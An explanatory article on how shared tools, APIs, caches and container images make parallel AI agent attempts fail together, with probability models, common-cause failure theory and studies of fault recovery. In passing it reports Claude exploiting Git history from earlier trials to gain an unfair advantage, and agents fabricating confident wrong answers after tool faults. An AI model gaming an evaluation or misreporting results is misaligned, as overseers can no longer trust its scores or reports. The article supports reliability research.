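# Buggy tools, faulty APIs and misconfigured environments shared by parallel AI agents

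## What parallel agents share when they use tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, querying a database or running code, and uses the results to choose its next action. Two runs of the same agent rarely go the same way, so people often start several on one task and keep the best result or the most common one. This helps against chance errors in a single run, but much less against a fault in something all the runs use, such as a search service that returns the wrong records or a software package missing from every copy of the environment, because the same fault affects every run.

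### The path of a tool call

Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes an agent as a loop around a model, with tools, memory and feedback from the environment. The harness is the ordinary program code that runs this loop. A report from United Nations University separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers, databases and APIs in which the agent acts. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another; a web service offers one over the network.)

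Suppose five agents each have to find out how many records in a library catalogue are in Portuguese and date from before 1950. In this example, each query follows the procedure that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes for Claude models.

1. The harness sends the model the task, together with a schema for each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request, here the name of the catalogue tool and two arguments, one for the language and one for the date. Nothing has run yet.
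3. The harness reads the arguments and sends the query to the catalogue service.
4. The service searches its database and returns a number, say 4,812.
5. The harness adds the number to the conversation and calls the model again, which either requests another tool call or writes its answer.

Now suppose the service has a bug and ignores the language condition. The catalogue holds 4,812 records from before 1950, but only 137 of them are in Portuguese. The reply has the same form as a correct one, and the model can't check how it was produced because, as Anthropic notes, the model receives the schema and the result but never the tool's implementation. All five agents report 4,812. They would do the same if the harness dropped an argument in step 3, and the model could not distinguish the two bugs.

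Many agents also run commands on a computer, which requires a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a container started from a stored template called an image. Red Hat, a software company, argues that developers need a separate sandbox layer because they cannot simply trust the agent's runtime and must limit the damage if an agent does something unintended. This isolation protects everything outside the sandbox from the agent, but it doesn't stop a mistake in the image from reaching every container started from it.

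The tools, web services, caches, databases and sandbox that an agent acts through make up the execution layer. This layer affects an agent's score on a benchmark. Older tests of language models could ignore it because, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* points out, static benchmarks score the model's output directly.

### Three ways to use several attempts

Parallel attempts are several agent runs on the same task that start separately, after which someone selects from or combines their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, calls each run a trial and recommends several per task because a model's output varies from run to run. This variation comes mostly from sampling, in which the model picks each next piece of text at random, choosing more likely pieces more often.

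When an automatic check exists, one good attempt is enough. A programmer who has tests for a bug fix can start ten agents and accept any fix that passes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises as k grows. If the answer is short, such as a number or a name, a majority vote can select it instead. Neither method works well for a long report or a design, so a judge, often another language model, reads the attempts and picks one. According to Anthropic's guide, program code checks results cheaply and reproducibly but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A model judge can handle open-ended work, but its verdicts vary and it needs calibration against human graders.

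In the catalogue case the vote comes out five to nil for the wrong number. The five agents would agree if the service were correct, and they agree now that it is wrong, so their agreement does not help anyone to tell the two cases apart. What look like five answers are five readings of one number from one program. (Agreement does make it less likely that a single agent garbled the query or misread the reply, but that is a different worry.)

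A judge that has only the five transcripts, the complete records of the runs, can't detect the error either, because each shows a sensible query and a reply with no visible fault. A check would catch the error only if its author got the right number from another source, since a check that queries the same service would pass all five attempts.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the same problem among agents that vote on whether to approve changes to computer systems. Three reviewers that query the same stale cache or faulty tool may provide no more evidence than one. The paper uses only theory and simulation, so it explains how this failure can happen but not how often it does in real systems.

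### What separately started attempts still have in common

A separate start normally keeps an agent from reading the other agents' conversations. Most of the execution layer stays common all the same.

| Shared component | What it is | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The template for every sandbox | The framework AutoGen's containers assumed one type of processor and failed to find files on Apple machines with another |
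| Package versions | The software libraries installed in the sandbox | The framework Letta failed to install because one library did not work with the installed version of Python |
| API and its documentation | The requests a service accepts, and the text that explains them | The documentation of the tool Browser Use gave a wrong command, and installations failed |
| Credentials | The keys with which the harness logs in to a service | A test page of the tool Phoenix crashed because its requests lacked credentials |
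| Rate limit | The cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time | A web search tool refuses a request because there have been too many |
| Cache | A store of earlier replies, kept to save time | Several reviewers read the same outdated monitoring data |
| Database | The records behind a service | A search in the framework Agno failed because of a wrong database configuration |
| Clock | The source of dates and times | The framework CAMEL mishandled timestamps when it wrote to an agent's memory |

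The rate-limit example comes from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* and the cache example from He and Yu. The other six are real bugs from *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), which examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The largest category, with 72 faults, concerned software dependencies and the environment. Another 21 faults concerned resources such as file paths, storage and databases, and 19 concerned access to outside services, including credentials. These counts cover problems that developers reported and fixed in program code, so they do not measure how many parallel attempts such faults spoil. They do show that faults can occur in many parts of the execution layer, and any attempt that runs the same version of the same code is exposed to the same bug.

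The attempts themselves can cause rate-limit errors, unlike the other problems in the table. Five agents on one account may exceed a limit that one agent would never reach, and five sandboxes on one machine may use up its memory. Anthropic's guide to testing lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of failures that affect several trials together. Shared components can also produce spurious successes, which are attempts that count as successful although the agent did not solve the task as intended. The guide reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history that earlier trials had left in Git, the program that records successive versions of files.

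Parallel attempts do differ in their sampling, and sometimes in their prompt or model. He and Yu call such differences nominal diversity and argue that they give no structural protection against a shared source of evidence. For example, three different models that read one corrupted data feed all still depend on it. In another of their examples, two reviewers each use their own API, so a fault in one API can mislead only one reviewer. But if both APIs query the same database, a fault there can mislead both. How independent two attempts are therefore depends on how far back someone traces their information.

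A fault domain is the set of attempts that a fault can reach. The catalogue bug's domain contains all five agents; if two of them used a different catalogue with its own software and data, it would contain three. He and Yu stress that an attempt within a fault's reach does not necessarily fail because of it. For example, an agent that downloaded the records from before 1950 and counted the Portuguese ones itself would have reached the correct count of 137.

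### Faults and failures

Much of the vocabulary is older than language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defined a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the cause, such as a defect in a component. A fault can lie dormant for years, and the catalogue bug, for example, doesn't affect anyone who searches by date alone. When one component fails, its failure becomes a fault for whatever depends on it, so a wrong count in a library's software can lead to a wrong answer from an agent.

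A shared fault affects several attempts at once, and engineers call the result a common-cause failure. The *Common Cause Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, uses ISO's definition, in which different items fail because of a single event and none of the failures causes another. A note to the definition adds that such failures reduce the effect of redundancy. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause events at American commercial nuclear plants, which covers both components that failed and components that would have failed if they had been needed.

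A loud fault produces a visible signal, such as an error message or a timeout. With a silent fault, the tool reports success but returns a plausible, wrong result. In Anthropic's format for tool results, the harness can return a message that a weather service is unavailable and set a flag that marks it as an error. An ordinary result, such as "15 degrees", is text without the flag. If the service wrongly reported 15 degrees when the real temperature was 5, the message would be identical to a correct report of 15 degrees. (Avižienis and colleagues speak of signaled and unsignaled failures. They use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all.) Bad program code can also turn a loud fault into a silent one. Shah and colleagues assigned 47 of the faults they studied to failure handling, a category that includes code that suppressed an error and let the system carry on in a wrong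 state.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as a rate limit, may clear if the agent waits and retries, while a persistent one, such as a missing credential, recurs on every call. The catalogue bug is both persistent and silent, so nothing in the reply would prompt an agent to retry, and retrying would not help.

Avižienis and colleagues note that identical copies of a system can protect against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. For design faults that recur reliably, they recommend copies with separate designs. Five runs that call the same buggy service are identical copies with respect to that service, so the extra runs don't protect against bugs in it that recur reliably.

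### Two similar patterns with different causes

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer because their models make the same reasoning error. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this in an experiment with 18,000 missions where one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Some of that overlap may come from the hand-off, since the second agent starts from the first one's output. But using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures, which suggests that the model is part of the cause. Once the models differed, using a different vendor made no significant further difference. In the catalogue case, changing the model would not remove the cause, because even an agent that reasoned perfectly would receive 4,812 from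 that query.

In the other pattern, one agent passes a mistake on to the next. The later failure is a consequence of the earlier one, so it is not a common-cause failure under the ISO definition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a study of 29,000 executions in which researchers deliberately corrupted messages between agents. Systems with a flat structure kept 53% task success, against about 3% for those that passed work along a sequence or down a hierarchy, because the flat structure offered another path for the evidence. An extra path helps only if it avoids the fault. In the catalogue case, the five agents exchange no messages and already have five paths, but all five end at the same service.

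A fault that starts with one agent can become shared when that agent damages something the others use. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examines coding systems in which a main agent divides a task among several sub-agents that share one environment. In one run, a sub-agent replaced the shared Git program, and later calls in that run used the altered version. In another, a sub-agent working on the JSON format overwrote a test file that a second sub-agent had just created for the Markdown format, and the second carried on with the wrong file without knowing it. Both faults count as shared from the moment of the damage because they reached the other agents through the execution layer rather than through a message.

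## How one shared fault limits what extra attempts can add

Running ten agents instead of one adds nine attempts. How much these raise the chance of success depends on how independently the attempts can fail. A small probability model can quantify this effect.

### A fault that lasts for the whole batch

A batch consists of k parallel attempts at one task. With probability q, the execution layer they share has a fault that lasts for the whole batch. Each attempt succeeds with probability p if the layer is healthy and with a lower probability f if it is faulty. Within either state, the attempts succeed or fail independently, because they differ only by chance.

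In a healthy layer all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same reasoning with f covers the faulty layer. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

pass@k = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)^k) + q(1 − (1 − f)^k)

Suppose the layer is faulty for one batch in ten (q = 0.1), and an attempt succeeds 80% of the time in a healthy layer (p = 0.8) and never in a faulty one (f = 0). A single attempt then succeeds 72% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.28^10, or 99.9997%. The formula gives 90%, because all ten attempts fail whenever the layer is faulty.

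| Attempts | Fault shared by the whole batch | Independent attempts with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 99.9997% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the second attempt, which adds 14.4 percentage points, and the third, which adds 2.9. The next seven add 0.7 combined. When f is zero, pass@k can't exceed 1 − q, which is 90% here, and a better model would not raise that limit. Even if every attempt in a healthy layer succeeded, pass@k would be 90% for any number of attempts.

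### Correlation and the effective number of attempts

Correlation measures how strongly attempts succeed and fail together. It is 0 for independent attempts and 1 for attempts that always have the same outcome. Write m for the average success rate, (1 − q)p + qf, which is 0.72 in the example. Two attempts both succeed with probability (1 − q)p² + qf², or 0.576, whereas two independent attempts would both succeed with probability m², or 0.5184. The difference between these is the covariance, and it simplifies to q(1 − q)(p − f)². Dividing it by the variance of a single attempt, m(1 − m), gives the correlation:

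r = q(1 − q)(p − f)² / (m(1 − m))

In the example, the correlation is 0.0576 / 0.2016, or about 0.29. Because the formula squares the gap between p and f, a fault that only slightly lowers each attempt's chance of success produces almost no correlation between attempts.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse teams of agents with a model in which every pair of agents has the same correlation. Under that assumption, the average of k results has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of one result. For independent results the factor would be 1/k. So k correlated attempts pin down an average only as well as this number of independent ones:

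effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The ten attempts in the example are worth 2.8 independent attempts, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1/r, or 3.5. If a developer estimates an agent's success rate from one batch of ten, the standard error is about 27 percentage points, but a developer who assumes the attempts are independent will calculate 14.

The effective number concerns the variance of an average, and it gives wrong answers about pass@k. With 2.8 independent attempts, pass@k would be about 97%, well above the true 90%. Even the correlation and the average together do not settle the matter. For yes-or-no outcomes, Liu and colleagues use a model in which all agents share a single outcome with probability r and are otherwise independent. With the same average of 72% and the same correlation of 0.29, ten attempts in their model would succeed 92% of the time, because the shared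 outcome is often a success. (They have in mind mainly agents with the same base model and prompt, and they tested their theory in synthetic simulations.)

### One fault per batch or a new one per call

The fault described so far persists across all attempts, as a missing package or a bug in the catalogue's software would. Other faults come and go. If a connection drops at random in one attempt out of ten, independently of the other attempts, the average success rate is still 72%, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9997% of the time. A benchmark that ran every task once would report 72% in both situations.

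Faults that occur independently can do more harm than a shared fault when an agent makes many calls. If each call fails with probability 0.1 and one failed call ruins the attempt, an attempt with 20 calls gets through them all only 12% of the time. The success rate per attempt drops to about 10%, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds just 64% of the time, which is worse than with the batch-wide fault. Retrying each failed call once is an easy fix that lowers the failure rate per call to 1% and brings pass@10 back up to 99.998%. Retrying doesn't help if the fault lasts longer than the batch.

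An average failure rate does not show whether a fault would block every attempt at a question or only some of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the agent that directed the others. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The filter would probably reject every attempt at a question if it reacted to the subject, but it might let the next attempt through if it reacted to chance wording. The count of 26 fits both explanations, and only repeated attempts at the same questions could show which is right.

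### The beta-factor model

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone ran AI agents in parallel. A power plant may have several pumps for one job, so that a single breakdown does no harm. But if one event can disable all the pumps, multiplying their individual failure probabilities understates the chance that they all fail. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures and date the first guideline on modelling them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

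The simplest model of shared faults is the beta-factor model, which engineers usually trace to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). It splits a component's failure probability into a share β that comes from common causes and a remainder that comes from failures of that component alone. The model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*).

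Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands would both fail once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1), that cause alone disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, and adding a third pump would not change that figure.

With f = 0, the model of parallel attempts has the same structure. The faulty layer is the common cause, and an attempt that goes wrong in a healthy layer is an individual failure. In the example, an attempt fails 28% of the time and the faulty layer accounts for 10 of those percentage points, so β is about 0.36. When some attempts succeed despite the fault, the closest match is the binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen also cover. In that model, a shock hits the whole group and each component then fails with a certain probability, which corresponds to 1 − f.

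The structure of the model applies to agents too, but the values estimated for nuclear plants don't. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from decades of plant records. Estimating β for agent tools would require similar records of how many attempts each fault spoiled.

### N-version programming

Extra copies of a program don't protect against mistakes in its design. N-version programming was meant to provide that protection. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote among the outputs. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes.

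*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts how research in the 1980s undermined the hope that independently written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that some inputs are hard for everyone, so such programs will tend to fail on the same ones. The next year, Knight and Leveson published a test of 27 independently written programs, which failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to Ghanem, two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents writing the programs and again found substantial overlap in their failures.

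Eckhardt and Lee assume that each input has its own probability of making a program fail. The probability that two programs both fail is then the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. If all inputs were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the programs would fail independently. Ghanem gives a more general version for a program that makes mistakes and a checker that misses them, which replaces the variance with the covariance of their failure rates.

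The shared-fault model is a special case with only two inputs, a healthy layer and a faulty one. Two attempts both fail 13.6% of the time. If failures were independent, this would be 7.8% (0.28²). The other 5.8 points are the covariance (0.0576) from the correlation formula. Hard tasks also produce covariance, so correlated results across a set of tasks don't prove that a tool is broken.

The general formula implies that independence is a property of a pair, so a checker may be independent of one programmer and correlated with another. The covariance can even be negative. Ghanem cites work by Littlewood and Miller showing that deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would. Two search services would complement each other this way if one were weak on old records and the other on recent ones.

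The comparison with agents is imperfect in one respect, because Knight and Leveson's programs failed through their own mistakes, whereas five agents that query a buggy catalogue may make no mistake. He and Yu also distinguish N-version research, which concerns coinciding errors inside the implementations, from their own work, which concerns sources outside them.

### Counting the faults that can decide a vote

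When attempts use several tools, caches and databases, it is hard to see at a glance which attempts depend on which resources. He and Yu propose listing the voters in each possible fault's domain, meaning the voters that fault could affect. The structural cut is the smallest number of faults whose domains together contain enough voters to decide the vote.

Suppose five reviewers vote on a change to a computer system and three approvals are enough. If three of the reviewers read the same outdated monitoring feed, the cut, meaning the smallest number of faults that can decide the vote, is 1, because a fault in that feed can mislead all three. If each reviewer had a separate source, the cut would be 3. It could not be higher, because the method also counts each reviewer's own possible error as a fault affecting only that reviewer, and three such errors would decide the vote.

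He and Yu prove that adding voters can't raise the cut if the number of required approvals stays the same, because any set of faults that reached enough voters before still reaches them afterwards. But adding voters can lower the cut. If three reviewers use sources A, B and C, one each, and two approvals are required, the cut is 2. If a fourth reviewer also uses source A, a fault in A alone reaches two reviewers, and the cut drops to 1.

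This theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary majority vote, in which the number of votes needed grows with the group. Three voters with separate sources have a cut of 2, and five have a cut of 3. But if all the voters use one source, the cut is 1 for a group of any size.

If an automatic check accepts any correct attempt, a batch fails only if every attempt fails, so the relevant count is the smallest number of faults that together affect every attempt. An extra attempt can never lower this number, and raises it only if it avoids those faults. A sixth agent that queries the buggy catalogue in the same way as the first five leaves the number at 1.

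He and Yu also simulated three reviewers voting on unsafe changes after a fault in one source of evidence. The table gives the share of unsafe changes that the reviewers approved by vote.

| Reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
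| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

In the simulation, He and Yu represented the reviewers with random draws and the three "models" with labels, without running any language model. They set the probability that a fault misleads a reviewer it reaches, and they left out faults in the model itself, which would have affected all three reviewers in the third row. The simulation therefore can't show that separate evidence matters more than different models in practice, because their assumptions built in that result.

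Voting can amplify a shared error. When a tool fault reached all three reviewers, each one erred about 91% of the time, but their two-of-three vote erred 97.8% of the time. In a group of five that needed three approvals, a fault led to an unsafe approval every time when it reached all five reviewers, compared with 11.6% of the time when it reached two.

To find out how real models behave, He and Yu have specified a benchmark of 120 tasks, but they report no model results on it. In one task, reviewers consider a proposal to delete a copy of a database that is still answering three queries. A monitoring service wrongly reports no queries, but the network records and the database's status page both show them. Either correct source is enough to make the right decision. Comparing reviewers who all get the incorrect source with reviewers who each get a different source would isolate the effect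 of shared evidence.

### Attempts that a fault reaches but does not spoil

The structural cut treats every voter that a fault can reach as lost, although a capable agent might notice that a result looks odd or find a way around it. He and Yu therefore define a second number, the fewest faults that actually lead to an unsafe approval, and prove that it is never smaller than the structural cut. Their proof assumes that approving an unsafe change is always a wrong judgement, that every wrong approval traces back to some fault on the list, and that the dependency map has no missing links. Under these assumptions, a cut of 3 guarantees that two faults can't cause an unsafe approval. A cut of 1 means only that a single fault might cause one, and neither number is a probability.

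This objection concerns f in the formula for pass@k. If agents in a faulty layer still succeed 10% of the time, ten attempts reach 96.5% instead of 90%, and there is no longer a fixed ceiling. But progress is slow, because it takes 22 attempts to bring the chance that every attempt fails below 1%, compared with four independent attempts at the same average success rate.

An average f can also hide faults that make success impossible. Suppose half of all faults leave a 20% chance of success and the other half leave none. The average is still 10%, but ten attempts now reach only 94.5%, and there is again a ceiling, at 95%.

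A majority vote benefits much less from a small f than an automatic check does. Suppose f is 0.3 and the failed attempts agree on one wrong answer, as the catalogue agents did. In a faulty layer, nine attempts include at least one correct answer 96% of the time, and a check could pick it out. A majority vote of the same nine is right only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single agent's 30%. For real agents, f depends on how often they accept a wrong result, which only experiments can measure.

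### When two attempts count as separate

The same two attempts can be separate with respect to one fault and joined with respect to another.

| Two attempts that use | A fault that affects one | A fault that affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Two APIs over one database | An outage of one API | A wrong record in the database |
| Two containers from one image | A file damaged in one container | A package missing from the image |
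| Two models behind one tool | A reasoning error peculiar to one model | A bug in the tool |
| A filtered search and a manual count of the same catalogue | A search filter that ignores the language | Records missing from the catalogue |

For the two APIs, the cut depends on which faults are listed. When a vote requires both reviewers to approve, the cut is 2 if the list contains only faults in the APIs and 1 if it also includes the database. He and Yu prove that discovering a shared ancestor such as the database can lower the cut but never raise it. People who haven't looked far for shared ancestors will therefore tend to overestimate their protection.

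Starting a fresh container removes any damage an agent did to the old one, and moving to another machine protects against broken hardware. Neither step fixes a mistake in the container image, because every container started from that image has it too. A separately built image would help, unless both builds download the same broken version of a package.

The manual count avoids the faulty filter and does not need a second service. It still relies on the same data, so it would miss any records the catalogue never received.

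### An experiment with a second path

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a second path helps, using real language models. It is the original source of the figures of 53% success for flat agent teams and about 3% for chains. The researchers gave teams of agents 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, then interfered with messages between the agents, for example by withholding a message, altering it or delivering only part of it.

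In all three team designs, a worker agent gathers evidence. In the sequential design, the evidence passes through a verifier to the agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical design, it goes to a supervisor. "Flat" here means only the sequential design plus a direct branch that takes the same evidence from the worker to the deciding agent, so comparing the flat and sequential designs comes close to a direct test of a second path.

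The flat design's advantage depended on where the fault occurred. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the message that handed over the finished evidence, the flat design succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two. When they altered that message, the advantage was about 42 points. When they interfered earlier, before the paths split, it was less than one point, because the same fault then affected both branches. In the main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault occurred at the handover, where the bypass could help, so the overall figure of 53% depends on that mix of faults.

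The study is also relevant to agents that run different models but share one tool. On 1,408 fault cases common to all the set-ups, switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat design rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The comparison covers only three models, but it fits the view that changing the model helps little when the needed information never arrives.

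In a smaller test with 18 runs per condition, Zhou and colleagues added protection that included checking the evidence and fetching it again if it looked wrong. This raised the sequential chain's successes from 0 to 18 when the fault affected only the first delivery. When the fault also affected the new deliveries, the chain had no successes, while the flat design still succeeded in all 18 runs through its bypass. When the fault reached every path, both designs failed every time, with or without the protection.

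Some runs reached by a fault still succeeded, even without a bypass. In the website administration tasks, agents worked in a loop and could look at the site again. With one of the models, chains and hierarchies lost a tool result in 110 runs. In 82 of those runs, they later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 all failed.

The bypass did little against silent failures, in which a run continues to a bad result without any error signal. These made up 17.6% of runs in the sequential design and 16.6% in the flat one. A second copy of the evidence helps when the first goes missing, but if both arrive and one is wrong, someone has to notice the difference and work out which to believe.

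The agents in this experiment cooperated on a task, and the faults were in their messages. For parallel attempts that share a tool, the experiment suggests that a second path helps if it splits off before the point where the fault enters.

### What a second tool path adds

If the original example had two tool paths with independent faults, each with the same 10% chance of being faulty, one attempt on each path would give a success rate of 92.2%. That is more than any number of attempts on a single path can reach. Five attempts on each path would give 99.0%. The second path raises the ceiling from 1 − q to 1 − q², and a third independent path would raise it to 1 − q³, or 99.9%.

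Paths are seldom fully independent, and the beta-factor model can describe the cases in between. Suppose the two paths are APIs with a common database, each path is faulty about 10% of the time, and β is the share of those faults that lie in the database. With five attempts on each path, the chance of at least one success is:

| Share of faults in the common database (β) | Success of ten attempts, five per path |
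|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 94.8% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

So a partly separate path still removes much of the risk, and it doesn't have to be as good as the main one. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time on the main path and 50% on the second when neither has a fault. If the faults are independent, ten attempts split evenly between the paths still have a 98.7% chance of at least one success.

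These figures assume an automatic check that recognises a correct result. If the agents vote on the answer instead, two paths with equal numbers of attempts may produce a tie, with five agents reporting 4,812 Portuguese records and five reporting 137. A third independent path could break the tie, or a person could look into it. In He and Yu's simulation, giving each reviewer separate evidence raised the rate of disagreement from 26% to 91%. Those rates depend on how the simulation was programmed, but in general, a fault that affects only some of the voters can show up as a disagreement that someone can investigate.

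## Whether agents notice a tool fault and recover from it

To finish a task despite a tool fault, an agent must notice that a result is wrong or missing, change its plan, and reach the goal by another route. In the catalogue example, one agent might accept the figure of 4,812. Another might suspect it but keep sending the same query, and a third might start downloading the records to count them and run out of time. None arrives at 137, so a test that records only success or failure would give all three the same result, although each failure needs a different remedy.

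How an agent should recover depends on the fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) matches each kind of error to a next step. If a service is briefly overloaded, the agent should repeat the call. If the call itself contains a mistake, such as an empty field, the agent should correct it and call again. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

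Retries help only with transient faults, since persistent ones recur on every call. If a transient fault has a 50% chance of clearing before each retry, at least one of three retries works 87.5% of the time. Woo and colleagues point out that retries can also do harm. A payment may go through even though the request timed out, and a retry may then charge the customer twice.

Agents often misjudge which kind of fault they face. In the first experiment by Woo and colleagues, five of six models retried at most 37% of calls that failed with a transient error. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made 15% of tool calls fail at random, and GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of the failed calls. When the tools also changed what they did during the task, that rate fell to 43.6%, because a failure could now mean either a random error or a lasting change in the tool.

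### The broken calculator

In an early experiment on silent faults, Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with a calculator's output. The researchers had altered that output by changing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell up to 47% below what they achieved without a calculator.

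The researchers then added a warning that the tool could be wrong and a request to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, which already scored 86%, gained three points. In an easier version, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and GPT-4 judged 91% to 97% of cases correctly. The warnings tended to make smaller models reject many correct results.

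Sun and colleagues also found that models caught errors more easily in problems they could solve without help. Arithmetic is therefore a favourable case for catching tool errors, since a model can redo a sum but can't recount a library's records from memory.

### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately in longer tasks. The experiment used 24 tasks from an established benchmark, in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel booking service and a trading account. Six models attempted the tasks with no fault and with each of four faults:

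- a timeout
- a tool that disappeared
- a renamed parameter, which made the tool reject the call
- a corrupted value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing

The corrupted value was the only fault that didn't produce an error message. Kraishan excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials, in which the fault never occurred.

Each fault occurred only once, usually early in the task, and later calls worked normally, so an agent that doubted a corrupted value could repeat the call. The missing tool seems to be an exception, since Kraishan describes it as a loss that no retry can undo. The experiment therefore mostly shows how agents handle brief faults.

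To measure whether agents noticed faults, Kraishan had a language model read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without telling the model whether there was a fault. The model's judgments agreed with a human's in 86% of the trials that both judged.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
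| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated loud faults as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall, compared with 58.8% for the silent fault. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of corrupted trials anyway, they caught the wrong value in only about 44% of the rest.

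Recovery also has to be measured against a baseline, because agents' results vary even without faults. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task, but two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Runs with timeouts ended in a different state 40% of the time, only slightly more often than fault-free runs did.

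This measure also does not cover what the agent tells the user. An agent that reported 4,812 Portuguese records would count as recovered because it would leave the catalogue unchanged. That helps explain how agents could overlook about 41% of corrupted values and still score 60.4%.

With all faults combined, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, but this link weakened when Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

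### Reasoning models

The six models were a reasoning model and an instruct model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, while instruct models reply more directly. The reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. There was no reliable difference in recovery between the two types.

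The gap in noticing was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek. An agent that spotted an error but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing, which may undercount noticing by models that do much of their thinking before the visible reply.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, instead tested four agents with and without their written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed the share of correct answers after a fault (45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without), but confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Written reasoning therefore made these agents more careful, whereas Kraishan's reasoning models voiced fewer doubts. The designs differ, since Kraishan compared models with different training rather than the same agents with and without reasoning. Neither experiment found that reasoning improved recovery.

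### Faults that do not go away

We can learn little about how agents handle a bug that recurs on every call from how they handle a fault that occurs once. Kaynar and colleagues compared transient faults, which cleared on half of all retries, with persistent faults, which never cleared. Every task had another route to the answer. Agents answered correctly in 60.0% of runs with a timeout but only 6.6% of runs with a permission error.

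Part of that gap came from the set-up, which normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers removed this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on permission errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. Agents can therefore repair some persistent faults, but they need both the access and the skill. They also have to notice the fault. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

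*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark in which faults are either loud or silent and either transient or persistent. (The paper's terms are "explicit" for loud, "implicit" for silent and "permanent" for persistent.) It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations.

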